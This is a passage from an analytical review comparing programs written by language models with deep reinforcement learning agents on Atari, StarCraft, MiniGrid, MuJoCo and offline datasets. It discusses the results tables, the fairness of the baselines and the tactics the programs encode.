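|---|---|
| PPO | 0.01 |
| DQN | 0.12 |
| Rainbow, an improved DQN | 0.40 |
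| Code from images (Weng) | 0.81 |
| ULD, the paper's own method | 0.96 |
| DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains inside it | 1.25 |

The two experiments may differ in other settings, so the ranking is approximate, but it suggests that code can score far above PPO and still below better algorithms given the same amount of play. The PPO figure also looks too low to be a fair test of PPO. In Atlantis, that version scored exactly 2,000, while random play scores 12,850, which suggests PPO was poorly set up. At the other extreme, *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) gives PPO a median of 1.73 over 56 games, so the meaning of "better than PPO" depends heavily on which PPO result is used.

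Comparing by step count can also put code at a disadvantage. If the PPO runs in Weng's comparison used the standard four frames per decision, their 10 million steps covered 40 million frames. PPO would then have made about as many decisions as the programs but played four times as many frames of each game.

Code has a different advantage when it can read the game's state directly. Kuang and colleagues gave their Python programs the position, size and velocity of every object, while the standard DQN and PPO agents in their comparison had to learn from pixels. Their starting program for Breakout also included a function for aiming at valuable bricks and digging tunnels through the wall, a well-known winning strategy. Part of the programs' success therefore came from the people who prepared the task. Weng's runs had no such help, and the programs that worked from images did better than those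 that read memory.

Access to the environment's source code would be a larger advantage, because a coding agent could read the rules instead of inferring them from play. Weng's instructions ruled this out, but the model may still have known what a game rewards before its first step, because people have spent decades writing about how to play Atari games. All 57 games are famous, so we cannot use this batch to measure how much such knowledge helped.

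Most comparisons leave out the language model's computation. Weng notes that the step counts exclude the computation used to read logs, write code and watch videos, so the batch doesn't measure the gap at equal compute. Running times are an imperfect substitute. Kuang and colleagues' program for Breakout scored 353 after 91 minutes, compared with 443 for PPO after 188 minutes and 302 for DQN after almost 27 hours. But they note that highly optimised deep RL, playing 32 copies of the game at once, can reach about 450 in 33 minutes. None of these times includes training the language model.

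Weng's games were also *deterministic*, so the same actions from the same starting point always led to the same result. Many deep RL tests add *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This stops an agent from succeeding with a memorised sequence of moves. Weng's batch did not use sticky actions, and its best program for Montezuma's Revenge followed an almost entirely fixed route.

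Deep RL researchers have also reported their results generously. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learnable Behavior Control* that the final scores reported for Agent57, a well-known Atari agent, were the highest it reached at any point in training. Scores fluctuate during training, so reporting the highest one favors lucky moments, much as choosing the best of six programs does.

### Pretraining as an unfair advantage

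A neural policy in these tests usually starts from random numbers, whereas the language model that writes a code policy has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their comparison "intentionally asymmetric" for this reason. They want to know how far pretraining can replace trial and error. They also argue the comparison is fair in practice, because someone with a problem to solve can choose either method and has no reason to ignore knowledge that a language model already has.

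The practical argument holds for tasks that resemble the tests. For a new task, it matters whether the model solved the tests by reasoning or by remembering published solutions. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill investigated this with NoiseWorld, a set of five randomly generated grid worlds. The agent has to cross a 10 × 10 board to reach a goal worth 1,000 points, losing one point per step. Some squares are walls, some hold the agent in place or send it back to the start with a certain probability, and some end the episode with a 1,000-point penalty. The model sees the layout but isn't told what each kind of square does.

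PromptPO matched the best deep RL method on all five boards and used fewer steps. But on two of the boards, both methods failed because neither learned that the agent had to visit two special squares in the right order before going to the goal. PromptPO succeeded on those two only after the researchers told it about the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill report that PromptPO matched or beat deep RL in 15 of 19 environments. That total includes the two boards where both methods failed, so 13 is more informative.

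Because the boards are random, the model can't have memorised the map, but it may still be familiar with the type of problem. Grid worlds are standard textbook exercises, and PromptPO wrote its best planning programs for them without feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that the model can choose an optimisation method that suits a problem, even in an environment it has never seen. This ability would transfer to new tasks much better than a memorised solution, but only to tasks that a known method can solve.

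PromptPO's results on simulated robots are also evidence against simple memorisation. The MuJoCo tasks are among the best-known benchmarks in deep RL, so a model that relied on published solutions should do well on them, but PromptPO did worse than deep RL on four of the six.

Deep RL also has a head start, because people have spent years improving its algorithms on these Atari games. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, tuned their agent's settings on eight of the 57 games they later used to evaluate it. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, automatically discovered the learning rule itself, using many agents that played all 57 games. A new agent trained with that rule starts with random weights but benefits from those agents' experience.

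Pretraining therefore affects the four gaps differently. At equal experience, it gives code a large advantage, so an early lead for code mostly shows how useful the model's prior knowledge is. After full training, the source of that knowledge matters much less, because premise 1 concerns how well the finished program performs. A cleaner experiment would give one coding agent two assignments with equal budgets, one restricted to ordinary programs and the other free to design and train a neural network. Both policies would then benefit from the same prior knowledge, so any difference would come from their form.

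### The strongest deep RL agents on Atari

On Atari, other deep RL agents have far outperformed PPO. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first deep RL agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. The agent needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at the normal 60 frames per second. Kapturowski and colleagues then built MEME, which did the same after 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. They compared both agents with MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game, and with a related agent called Muesli.

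| Agent | Frames per game | Median score | Games above human, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEME | 200 million | 8.48 | 54 |
| MuZero | 200 million | 10.06 | 49 |
| Muesli | 200 million | 10.77 | 52 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 11.85 | 57 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 19.33 | 57 |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 20.41 | 51 |

Code scores far below these agents. Weng's median of 0.83 is about one-thirteenth of Muesli's, and even the best-run figure of 1.18 is about one-ninth. Scores around 1 are therefore far below what neural policies can reach. However, these agents used at least ten times the 20 million frames allowed in each of Weng's runs, so the table doesn't show what code could reach with a similar budget.

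The human reference is also below the best human play. Fan and colleagues trained an agent that beat the human world record in 24 of the 57 games within a billion frames. Its mean score was about 101. Its median was 19.34, almost the same as Agent57's, when both were calculated from the highest scores during training.

The results for individual games are less one-sided. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) lists final scores after 200 million frames with sticky actions. In Breakout, DreamerV3 scored 384, MEME 521 and BTR, a more recent relative of Rainbow, 613. The program in Weng's separate Breakout experiment scored the maximum of 864, although without sticky actions. In Asterix, code did well compared with PPO, but DreamerV3 scored 441,763, or about 53 times the human reference on the normalised scale.

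Much of the more recent research focuses on efficiency and the hardest games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tests an agent called Wayfarer on ten games where progress has been slow, including Skiing and Montezuma's Revenge. Wayfarer learns reusable skills, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, and treats each as a single choice. After 200 million frames with sticky actions, its median score over the ten games was 0.69, similar to DreamerV3's. No agent in that comparison scored above zero in Pitfall!. Agent57 and MEME had already passed the human reference on all ten games, but they learned from many copies of each game at once, while Wayfarer learned from one. On these games, a code policy would not need a score of 10 or 20 to compete with a neural policy trained on a single copy of the game.

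## Results on games and navigation tasks with readable state

Weng's programs had to find every object in a screen image or in the game's memory before they could act on it. In most other tests of code policies, the program does not have to do this because it receives a *readable state*, meaning observations given as named quantities, such as a ball's position and speed. These are the easiest conditions for code. Between 2024 and late 2026, programs working from readable state went from solving toy grid worlds to winning team battles in StarCraft.

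### Language models as a source of raw material

In 2024 language models could rarely write a strong policy alone, so researchers used the models' programs as starting points for a search. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4 Turbo on ten tasks in Karel, the toy robot language. In DoorKey, one of the hardest, the robot must find a marker that opens a door, then put that marker down on a second one in the next room. The model's programs had the right two stages but navigated badly, and they earned about half of the full reward. A *hill-climbing* search, which tries random changes to a program and keeps the best result, turned them into complete solutions within about 500,000 program evaluations. Earlier search methods still earned only about half the reward after a million evaluations.

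Each evaluation ran the program on 32 versions of the task, so finding the solution took roughly 16 million episodes. The search was still necessary, because when Liu and colleagues asked the model to revise its own programs instead, progress stopped within two rounds. The experiment shows that a language model speeds up the search for code, but it does not show how code compares with a neural policy, because every rival method also produced programs.

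In *InnateCoder*, Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players gather resources, train units and fight. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, for 120 programs each in a small policy language. The programs played badly, but parts of them were useful, such as a loop that trains up to five workers. Software cut the programs into pieces and discarded any piece that behaved just like another. A hill-climbing search then built new programs from the remaining pieces and some random code, testing them in games against its own earlier programs.

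The resulting programs won more than 70% of their matches against a PPO network on a 16-by-16 map. Both methods trained for 300 million steps, which took PPO about three days with a GPU and the search less than 36 hours on a single CPU. Moraes and colleagues also played their programs against the winners of three earlier MicroRTS competitions. The table counts a draw as half a win.

| Model that supplied the pieces | Against COAC, written by people | Against Mayari, written by people | Against RAISocketAI, trained by deep RL |
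|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 44% | 58% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 46% | 73% |

RAISocketAI had a larger computing budget than the search, so the 70% and 73% are impressive. But the result against RAISocketAI falls to 36% when the pieces come from GPT-4o, and each figure averages only nine programs on four maps, so it is hard to say whether the programs or the network are stronger. The policy language also supplies ready-made commands such as harvesting resources or attacking any enemy in range, so some of the programs' skill comes from the people who designed the language.

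### Atari games with the objects already labelled

By 2025 a language model could write and revise a whole Atari policy without a separate search. Kuang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 rounds of revision on each of three games. They compared the best programs with published results for DQN and PPO.

| Game | Code | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Breakout | 353 | 302 | 443 | 30 |
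| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 1,383 | 939 | 1,669 |

Code comes first in Pong and second among the three methods in the other two games, so the methods are roughly level. They differ more clearly in development time. The Pong program took 43 minutes to develop, against 2 hours 24 minutes for PPO, and the Space Invaders program took 36 minutes, against 5 hours 39 minutes. Space Invaders was the hardest game to give feedback on, because its screen holds so many objects that only 15 steps of play fitted into each prompt. This may partly explain why the program stayed well below the human score.

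In September 2026, Ahmed and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, write programs to play six Atari games. The programs used fewer than 60,000 steps on most games, and they beat PPO on all six when PPO had 100,000 steps of training. With 20 million steps, PPO overtook them on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but the programs stayed ahead on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby.

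Each score is the median of the best episodes from three runs, which favours lucky episodes. The Pong program lost to PPO by at most 3 points, since it scored 18 out of a possible 21. The loss on Breakout probably reflects a small model and a limit of 20 episodes rather than a weakness of code policies, since the program Codex wrote for Weng reached the maximum score of 864.

The winning programs tended to act on where objects were heading. In Space Invaders, for example, the model added rules that estimate how soon each falling bullet will arrive and move the player out of the way. Such rules take only a few lines of code when the state lists every bullet's position and speed.

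### Sixteen tasks with the source code open

In the broadest test so far, published in November 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the model even more help by letting it read the source code of each environment. The agent, Codex running GPT-6 Astra, could look up exactly how actions change the world, what earns a reward and what ends an episode. It then wrote a program, tried it, read the scores and trajectories, and revised it, using at most 1,600 episodes per task. Its instructions ruled out training a model or loading trained weights.

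Codex could read the rules only while writing the program, and the finished program received the same observations as the neural policy it competed with. In StarCraft, for instance, each unit ran its own copy of the program and received only information within its sight range, its legal actions, and its previous action.

There were 16 tasks in four families:

- StarCraft battles between small groups of units.
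- Particle tasks, in which simple agents move around a plane and cooperate, for example by spreading out to cover a set of landmarks.
- MiniGrid mazes, in which the agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid.
- Box2D physics tasks, such as landing a spacecraft.

Each task family had its own neural baseline. StarCraft used QMIX, which trains a network for each unit from a reward that the whole team shares. The particle tasks used MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, while MiniGrid used DQN and Box2D used PPO. Zhang and colleagues averaged all results over three runs. For the last column of the table, they repeated the experiment without letting Codex read the source code.

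| Task | Neural baseline | Code | Code, no access to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **StarCraft, games won** | | | |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots (3s_vs_5z) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 Marines against 9 (8m_vs_9m) | 95% | 85% | 79% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 (3s5z_vs_3s6z) | 6% | 100% | 93% |
| 6 units against 24 (corridor) | 0% | 99% | 94% |
| **Particle tasks, return (closer to zero is better)** | | | |
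| Spread, 3 agents | −74.1 | −47.5 | −47.3 |
| Spread, 5 agents | −186.4 | −82.7 | −83.2 |
| Reference | −9.9 | −8.4 | −8.6 |
| Speaker-Listener | −8.3 | −7.5 | −7.6 |
| **MiniGrid, episodes solved** | | | |
| DoorKey | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| FourRooms | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| **Box2D, return** | | | |
| LunarLander | 228 | 290 | 291 |
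| LunarLander with wind | 148 | 278 | 281 |

The table leaves out two walking tasks, on which code beat PPO but lost to DreamerV3. Counting those, code beat the baseline on 15 of 16 tasks. In StarCraft, it won 96% of games on average, against 43% for QMIX. The code scores come from the same 100-episode tests used to choose which program to keep, so they are slightly inflated, but by far too little to explain most of the margins.

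Each task also had a second baseline, which learns to predict the environment. These second baselines scored higher than code on the two walking tasks, Speaker-Listener and the Marine battle. On the other 12 tasks, neither baseline scored higher than code.

### Why StarCraft battles suit a program

Zhang and colleagues published their complete StarCraft programs, which help to explain the wide margins. In the battle of 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots, code won every game and QMIX won 6%. Stalkers shoot from a distance, while Zealots have to get next to their target. StarCraft players have two standard tactics for such a fight. The shooters back away between shots, which players call *kiting*, and the team attacks one enemy at a time, which is *focus fire*. Simplified, the program's rules for these tactics are:

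```
Stalker:
    danger = distance to the nearest enemy Zealot
    if danger < 2.8,
    or danger < 5.7 and the last shot was under 4 steps ago:
        move away from the visible enemies
    otherwise:
        shoot a target in range, or approach one

Zealot:
    choose the enemy Stalker with the lowest value of
        0.2 × health + 0.1 × shield + 2 × distance / 9
    attack it if it is in range, otherwise move toward it
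```

The Stalker rule uses two distances because a Stalker must wait between shots. While it waits, it loses little by retreating from Zealots that are still 5.7 map units away. Once it can shoot again, it holds its ground until a Zealot comes within 2.8 units. To choose a direction, the program adds up a push away from each enemy, with a strength of 1 divided by the distance, so closer enemies have more influence.

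The Zealot rule weighs an enemy's weakness against its distance, with health and shield measured as fractions of their maximum. Suppose one Stalker is unhurt and 3 units away, and another is 3.6 units away with half its health and no shield. The unhurt Stalker scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.67 = 0.97 and the damaged one scores 0.1 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.90, so the Zealot attacks the damaged one. The Zealots don't send each other messages, but those standing close together get similar scores from the same formula, so they usually choose the same target. In one recorded game, all five attacked a single Stalker for ten steps and then switched to the next one together.

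In the formula, one extra unit of distance adds 0.22 to the score, more than a full health bar adds. The Zealots therefore mostly attack the nearest Stalker, and health matters only when distances are nearly equal. A reader might guess otherwise, and could not learn this from the win rate or from watching a few games.

The program for *corridor*, where 6 units face 24, is about 20 lines long. It sends each unit in a fixed direction on the first step, then moves the group the same way until step 12 or until an enemy is close. After that, each unit attacks the closest enemy within reach, and health matters only when several enemies are about equally close. Code won 99% of these games and QMIX won none. A network that learns by trial and error has to find a sequence like this by chance before any reward can reinforce it, but a language model can write the moves down directly if it can work out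 a good position from the rules or a few trial games.

Both programs need only a few named quantities and four directions of movement, so small numerical errors do little harm. A fixed opening also keeps working for both, because the battles start the same way every time and the computer opponent follows a script.

### The battle that code lost

In the battle of 8 Marines against 9, both sides have the same long-range unit, so there is no short-range enemy to back away from. The smaller team has to waste fewer shots and spread the damage it takes. In the published program, each Marine estimates which enemy every teammate will shoot and how much damage that will do, so that it doesn't fire at an enemy that is about to die anyway. Badly wounded Marines step back and a healthy one moves forward.

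These estimates depend on whether teammates' guns are ready to fire, which a Marine cannot see. The program therefore counts half a shot per teammate on each step, as a comment in the code explains. It also contains very narrow exceptions, including a move that only unit 5 can make, and only on the fourth step. The outcome of this battle seems to depend on the exact timing and spacing of many similar units, which is easier to fit by training than to write as rules.

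The three programs behind the 85% average performed very differently. The mean and standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues report imply that the programs won 65, 91 and 100 games out of 100. By the same reasoning, QMIX's three networks varied less, winning 28, 31 and 32 games out of 32. Each method produced one policy with a perfect record, and code had the lower average because one of its three programs did badly. This variation would matter little to a developer who tested several programs and kept the best, but writing only one would be risky.

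### Sparse rewards

In most of these environments, deep RL depends on frequent small rewards. StarCraft normally rewards a team for damaging and killing enemies, so a network gets some guidance long before its first win. Zhang and colleagues removed these rewards from both the game and the source code, leaving only the reward at the end, and repeated the experiment.

QMIX then won no games on any of the four maps. Code still won 100% of games on three of them, but its win rate on the Marine battle fell from 85% to 56%, so feedback about partial success seems to matter on the map where the tactics are hardest to write down. In LunarLander with wind, a safe landing now earned 100 points and a crash lost 100. Code averaged 97, which means it landed safely about 99% of the time, while PPO averaged −19.

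Trial and error works poorly when rewards are sparse, because an agent that never succeeds learns nothing about what success requires. Codex could instead read the success condition in the source code and reason backward from it. The test therefore shows that understanding the task in advance helps, but not that a neural policy couldn't carry out the same behaviour, since a network trained to imitate the program wouldn't need the rewards either.

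### Following instructions in BabyAI

BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent must follow instructions in simple English, such as going to several objects in order or putting one object next to another. Zhang and colleagues used it to test learning from fixed data. For each of six tasks, Codex and six learning algorithms received 2,000 recordings of expert play, and Codex could also read the source code. Codex could not try its programs in the environment before the final test.

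The programs succeeded in 99% of episodes on average. The best learned baseline, the Decision Transformer, averaged 65%. It is a network that predicts the next action from a record of recent play. The gap was widest on putting one object next to another, where code succeeded every time and no learned policy succeeded more than 19% of the time. On BossLevel, which combines all the kinds of instruction, code scored 96% and the Decision Transformer 45%.

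The recordings made no difference to Codex. In a separate test without them, its programs succeeded in every episode of all six tasks. BabyAI's source code defines every form an instruction can take and how the game decides that the agent has followed it, so Codex could write a program that handles each form. The neural policies had to infer these rules from examples. They also received only the last 20 steps of play, while the program for BossLevel took 159 steps per episode on average and could store all of them.

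The 99% and 65% scores therefore measure different abilities. The neural score measures how much these algorithms learned from 2,000 examples, and the code score how well a model can turn published rules into a working program. The second ability is valuable wherever accurate rules exist, as they do for most software, but there is no source code for a real kitchen where a robot has to follow instructions.

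### How much the source code helped

Reading the source mattered less on the 16 tasks where Codex could also experiment. Without the source, Codex had only a task description, documentation of the observations and actions, and its own trials. Its programs did worse on eight tasks, better on three and equally well on five. The StarCraft average fell from 96% to 91.5%, still more than twice QMIX's 43%. All four MiniGrid tasks stayed at 100%.

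For example, the source code of FourRooms, a MiniGrid maze, shows that each inner wall has exactly one opening. A program written with this knowledge can mark the rest of a wall as solid as soon as it sees the gap, without exploring further. Programs written with access to the source averaged 28.4 actions per episode, compared with 34.4 for those written without it. Both groups always reached the goal, so success rates alone don't show this difference.

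The source code helped much more when Codex could not experiment, because a fixed set of recordings often can't make up for not knowing the rules the way trial and error can. In a simulated kitchen where a robot has to complete four jobs, Codex worked only from recordings, few of which showed complete successes. Its programs completed all four jobs in 92% of episodes with the source code, compared with 3% without it. The recorded rewards showed that the robot had finished some job but not which one, and the source code supplied that information.

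Even the version without source code does not show how Codex would do on an unfamiliar task, because these benchmarks, like the Atari games, are well known, and GPT-6 Astra may have learned from their public code in training.

### Whether the baselines were strong enough

Some of the widest margins in Zhang and colleagues' results are over baselines that were weak or not fully trained. QMIX trained for about 2 million steps, while the baselines for the other three families trained for 10 million. Several results from the same experiments suggest that QMIX could have improved with more training.

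On *corridor*, one of three runs of MBVD, the second StarCraft baseline, first reached an 80% win rate at 2,002,383 steps, just before its training ended at about 2.05 million. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where QMIX averaged 6%, Zhang and colleagues also trained it with a shorter sight range. Its average rose to 31%, and the spread implies that one network won 93% of its games while the other two won none. QMIX can therefore learn to win this battle even with less information, but it usually doesn't within 2 million steps. These experiments don't show how often it would succeed after 10 million steps, so the gap between 96% and 43% reflects short training, not the best that neural policies can do.

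The MiniGrid baseline, DQN, has a different weakness: it chooses each action from the current view, while the programs can store a map and remember what they have seen. This matters a great deal when the agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch. DQN scored 0% on DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When Zhang and colleagues added rewards for getting closer to the key, the door and the goal, DQN still solved only 12% of episodes. DreamerV3, which keeps a memory, solved 80% of DoorKey episodes after 400,000 steps in all three runs.

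| MiniGrid task | Steps for DreamerV3 to reach 80% | Steps for code to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| FourRooms | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 3,500,000, in one run of three | 1,643 |
| Memory | not reached in 10 million | 1,221 |

Compared with this stronger baseline, the methods differ on DoorKey and FourRooms mostly in how much experience they need, and much less in final performance. Memory is the exception, because even DreamerV3 never reached 80%. In that task, the agent sees an object at the start, walks down a corridor and has to pick the matching object at the end. A program can do this with one stored variable, whereas a network has to learn what to remember and for how long.

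The evidence for premise 1 on these tasks therefore depends on how code and neural networks are compared. At equal experience, code is far ahead, usually by a factor of ten or more. After full training, the best evidence is from MicroRTS, where PPO lost most of its matches even after 300 million steps, but that comparison covers a single map and relies on a hand-made policy language. At equal cost, the gap is unknown because Zhang and colleagues give prices only for the code. Codex used about $17 of computation per StarCraft map, $26 per particle task and less than $1 per MiniGrid task. At these prices, a developer with a similar task could try a code policy first and train a network only if the code fell short.

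## Results on continuous control and raw images

DreamerV3 beat Zhang and colleagues' programs on two robot walking tasks. In both, the program commands the motor at each hip and knee at every time step. Researchers call this *continuous control* because an action is a set of numbers on a continuous scale instead of a choice from a short list. Code policies have done much worse on walking robots than on games with readable state, and raw images are their other weak point.

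### Why joint torques are hard to write as rules

A motor moves a joint by applying a *torque*, or turning force. Even a simple rule that sets each motor's torque to a weighted sum of everything the robot observes can need many weights. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 17 observed quantities and 6 motors for MuJoCo's HalfCheetah, so this rule needs 17 × 6 = 102 weights. The Humanoid has 376 quantities and 17 motors, which makes 6,392 weights. The weights also depend on one another, because the right torque at the knee changes with the hip's motion.

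Small errors can quickly make a robot fall. In an early program for BipedalWalker, the easier of the two walking tasks, the robot's body moved ahead of its supporting foot before the next step, and the robot fell. After Codex lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, the robot in the recorded run walked until time ran out.

People also have few words to describe a good torque. A StarCraft player can say "back away until the gun is ready", and language models' training data contains plenty of such advice. The HalfCheetah prompt of Ahmed and colleagues includes a recorded step with the motor commands −0.113, 0.137, 0.816, −0.492, 0.178 and −0.282, which earned −0.41 points. General writing about running doesn't help anyone decide which of these six numbers to change.

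### Hand movements compared with joint torques

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill tested PromptPO on both discrete and continuous actions. It fell short of deep RL in four of 19 environments, all from MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant, HalfCheetah and a pole balanced on a cart. Of the other two MuJoCo tasks, it learned one, reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, much faster than deep RL. It learned the other, swimming, about as well as deep RL but needed many more steps.

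In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, an action specifies how far to move the hand and where to place the gripper's fingers. PromptPO learned to press a button, open a door, open a drawer, and pick up and place an object. On all four tasks, it needed far fewer steps than SAC (soft actor-critic), a deep RL algorithm that learns from stored experience. Its final scores matched SAC's on three tasks and were higher on picking and placing.

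Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that language models can reason about hand movements but struggle with torques. That is plausible, but the type of controller PromptPO wrote probably contributed too. On every robot task, it wrote one that pushes in proportion to an error. This works well for an arm, whose hand only has to move toward the handle, but badly for walking, because legs have to swing back and forth and have no single position to aim for. Trouble with torques doesn't easily explain the loss on the pole, since one force controls the cart and the two-line CartPole rule shows that a short formula can keep a pole up.

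Code policies can work with continuous actions. PromptPO also wrote rules that dose insulin for a simulated diabetic patient every five minutes for 20 days, and rules that set the acceleration of automated cars merging onto a highway. Both beat PPO within the training budget. People have written far more about insulin doses and merging traffic than about the torque at a robot's knee.

### Fitted controllers on ten MuJoCo tasks

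Ahmed and colleagues asked the language model only for readable features, not torques, and used random search to find the weights. The table compares their returns on ten MuJoCo tasks with the highest returns listed in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The comparison favours deep RL because the code scores are medians over several runs, and it is rough because the two papers may use slightly different versions of the tasks.

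| Task | Motors | Code | Deep RL, highest listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 1 | 9,359 | 9,355 |
| Reacher (closer to zero is better) | 2 | −9 | −4 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 321 | 347 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1,155 | 3,749 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 3,959 | 8,718 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 1,389 | 6,704 |
| Ant | 8 | 1,004 | 5,787 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 473 | 6,583 |
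| HumanoidStandup | 17 | 127,370 | 216,170 |

Code policies achieve returns close to those of deep RL on the two balancing tasks and on Swimmer. On the six tasks with three or more motors, their returns are between 7% and 59% of the highest listed return.

Some of the code policies' scores also overstate how well the robots walk. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid award points for every step the robot stays upright. The Hopper and Walker2d controllers moved only 1.5 and 3.1 metres in 1,000 steps, so most of their return came from standing. The Humanoid drifted 0.44 metres backwards and collected 512 points for staying upright, more than its total return of 473. The standard Humanoid task awards 5 points per upright step, which would mean it fell after about 100 of a possible 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah and Swimmer award no such points, so their scores reflect real movement. The HalfCheetah controller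 ran 213 metres and the Swimmer covered 12.8 metres.

Ahmed and colleagues compared code with two systems that plan using a written world model, and with published scores for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a deep RL method that learns from recordings. They did not train PPO on these tasks. Code beat CQL on all ten tasks, but CQL was an easy baseline, scoring −1.3 on HalfCheetah. It is also unclear how much the written features contributed, because the paper doesn't report a run of the search on the raw observations. Earlier work had shown that the same search method can rival deep RL on MuJoCo walking tasks by fitting a linear rule, without a language model.

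### A written gait with a planner on top

*Learning Beyond Gradients* reports the highest scores for code on these robots. Weng's programs averaged 6,006 on Ant and 11,837 on HalfCheetah over five episodes each, and Weng says both scores are within the range of common deep RL results. Both programs combine a written gait with a planner.

The gait is a repeating rhythm. On Ant, each leg has its own clock, with the left and right legs half a cycle apart. The clock gives a target angle for each joint, and the program pushes the joint toward it. For the hips, the rule is roughly:

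```
target angle  = wave(leg's clock) + correction for heading
motor command = gain × (target angle − current angle)
```

Weng had not asked for this form. Codex read how the task defines its observations and rewards, then proposed the rhythm itself, and the first version was already far better than random movement. Codex improved the gait by correcting the robot's heading and adding faster waves on top of the basic one. A broad search over the gait's numbers gave no reliable improvement, so Codex added *model-predictive control* (MPC), which chooses each action by simulating a short stretch of the future. At every step, the program:

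1. computes the gait's normal action;
2. draws dozens of short plans, each a series of small corrections to the gait;
3. runs every plan in its own copy of the MuJoCo simulator and scores the result;
4. applies the first correction of the best plan and uses the rest as a starting point for the next search.

| Version of the Ant program | Score | Environment steps used so far |
|---|---|---|
| First gait | 2,292 | 5,000 |
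| With heading correction | 2,858 | 20,000 |
| With faster waves added | 3,162 | 50,000 |
| First version with a planner | 3,636 | 62,000 |
| Planner reuses its previous plan | 5,165 | 85,000 |
| Faster gait and larger corrections | 5,759 | 95,000 |
| Gait adapts to the robot's speed | 6,146 | 106,300 |

The last score comes from a single episode, and the average of 6,006 comes from a later test of the same program.

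The planner makes the comparison with a *model-free* network, which learns without a way to predict its environment, unequal. A PPO or SAC network turns an observation into an action in one pass, but Weng's program runs the simulator's own physics while it acts. One of the early planners tried 48 plans of eight steps each, or 384 simulated steps for every real one. A 1,000-step episode therefore involves 384,000 simulated steps, more than three times the 106,300 steps in Weng's log for the whole project, which counts only real steps. On a physical robot, the planner would also have to work with an imperfect model of the physics.

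The gait alone is a fairer comparison with a model-free network, and its score of 3,162 is about 55% of the highest Ant return in the earlier table. But it took only 50,000 steps to develop. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025), SAC scored 1,253 on Ant after 100,000 steps. Deep RL researchers usually train for longer. For example, *FlashSAC* (2026) trains most methods for 1 million steps on MuJoCo and PPO for 4 million. Written gaits therefore seem to follow the same pattern as Weng's Atari programs, which lead deep RL early but lose that lead as the networks train longer. For HalfCheetah, Weng reports no score for the gait alone.

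Access to the physics doesn't explain the whole result, however. Ahmed and colleagues quote a score of 893 on HalfCheetah for a planner that also used the true simulator. That planner had to find all six motor commands without a starting gait, whereas Weng's only had to adjust a gait that already worked. The written gait therefore probably contributed a good deal to the 11,837, although the two planners may differ in other ways.

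### Walking tasks and recorded data

On BipedalWalker, Zhang and colleagues' programs averaged 296, compared with 209 for PPO. DreamerV3 scored higher than the programs, but probably not by much, since a complete walk earns roughly 300 points. In the Hardcore version, which adds obstacles, the programs averaged −13 and PPO −96. A robot loses 100 points when it falls, so these robots often fell.

Code also lost most of its usual advantage in the number of steps needed on BipedalWalker. It took 529,773 steps to reach the score of the weakest PPO network, while PPO took 633,333. In LunarLander without wind, code took 20,316 steps and PPO took more than 2 million. Reading the source code helped more on BipedalWalker than on most tasks. Without it, the average score fell to 236, and the three programs differed much more from one another.

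Zhang and colleagues then tested learning from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot and navigation data. As in BabyAI, Codex had recordings and source code but no trial runs. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The learned methods include CQL; implicit Q-learning (IQL), which also estimates the value of recorded actions; and behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the recordings.

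| Task family | Code | Best learned method, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D: pushing a ball through a maze | 176.9 | 62.0 (CQL) |
| Kitchen: a robot arm doing four jobs | 90.2 | 54.4 (IQL) |
| AntMaze: walking Ant through a maze | 71.7 | 63.0 (IQL) |
| Locomotion: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d | 59.9 | 80.6 (CQL) |
| Adroit: a five-fingered hand | 17.4 | 34.8 (behaviour cloning) |

The gap between code and CQL on locomotion depends heavily on the quality of the recordings. When the recordings included expert movement, code averaged 98 and CQL 102. With recordings from a single mediocre policy, the averages were 56 and 67. With recordings of mixed quality, gathered while a network was still learning, they were 26 and 73. CQL estimates how much reward each action leads to, so it can favor the better actions in a mixed set, whereas a program that mainly imitates recorded actions will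 imitate the bad ones too.

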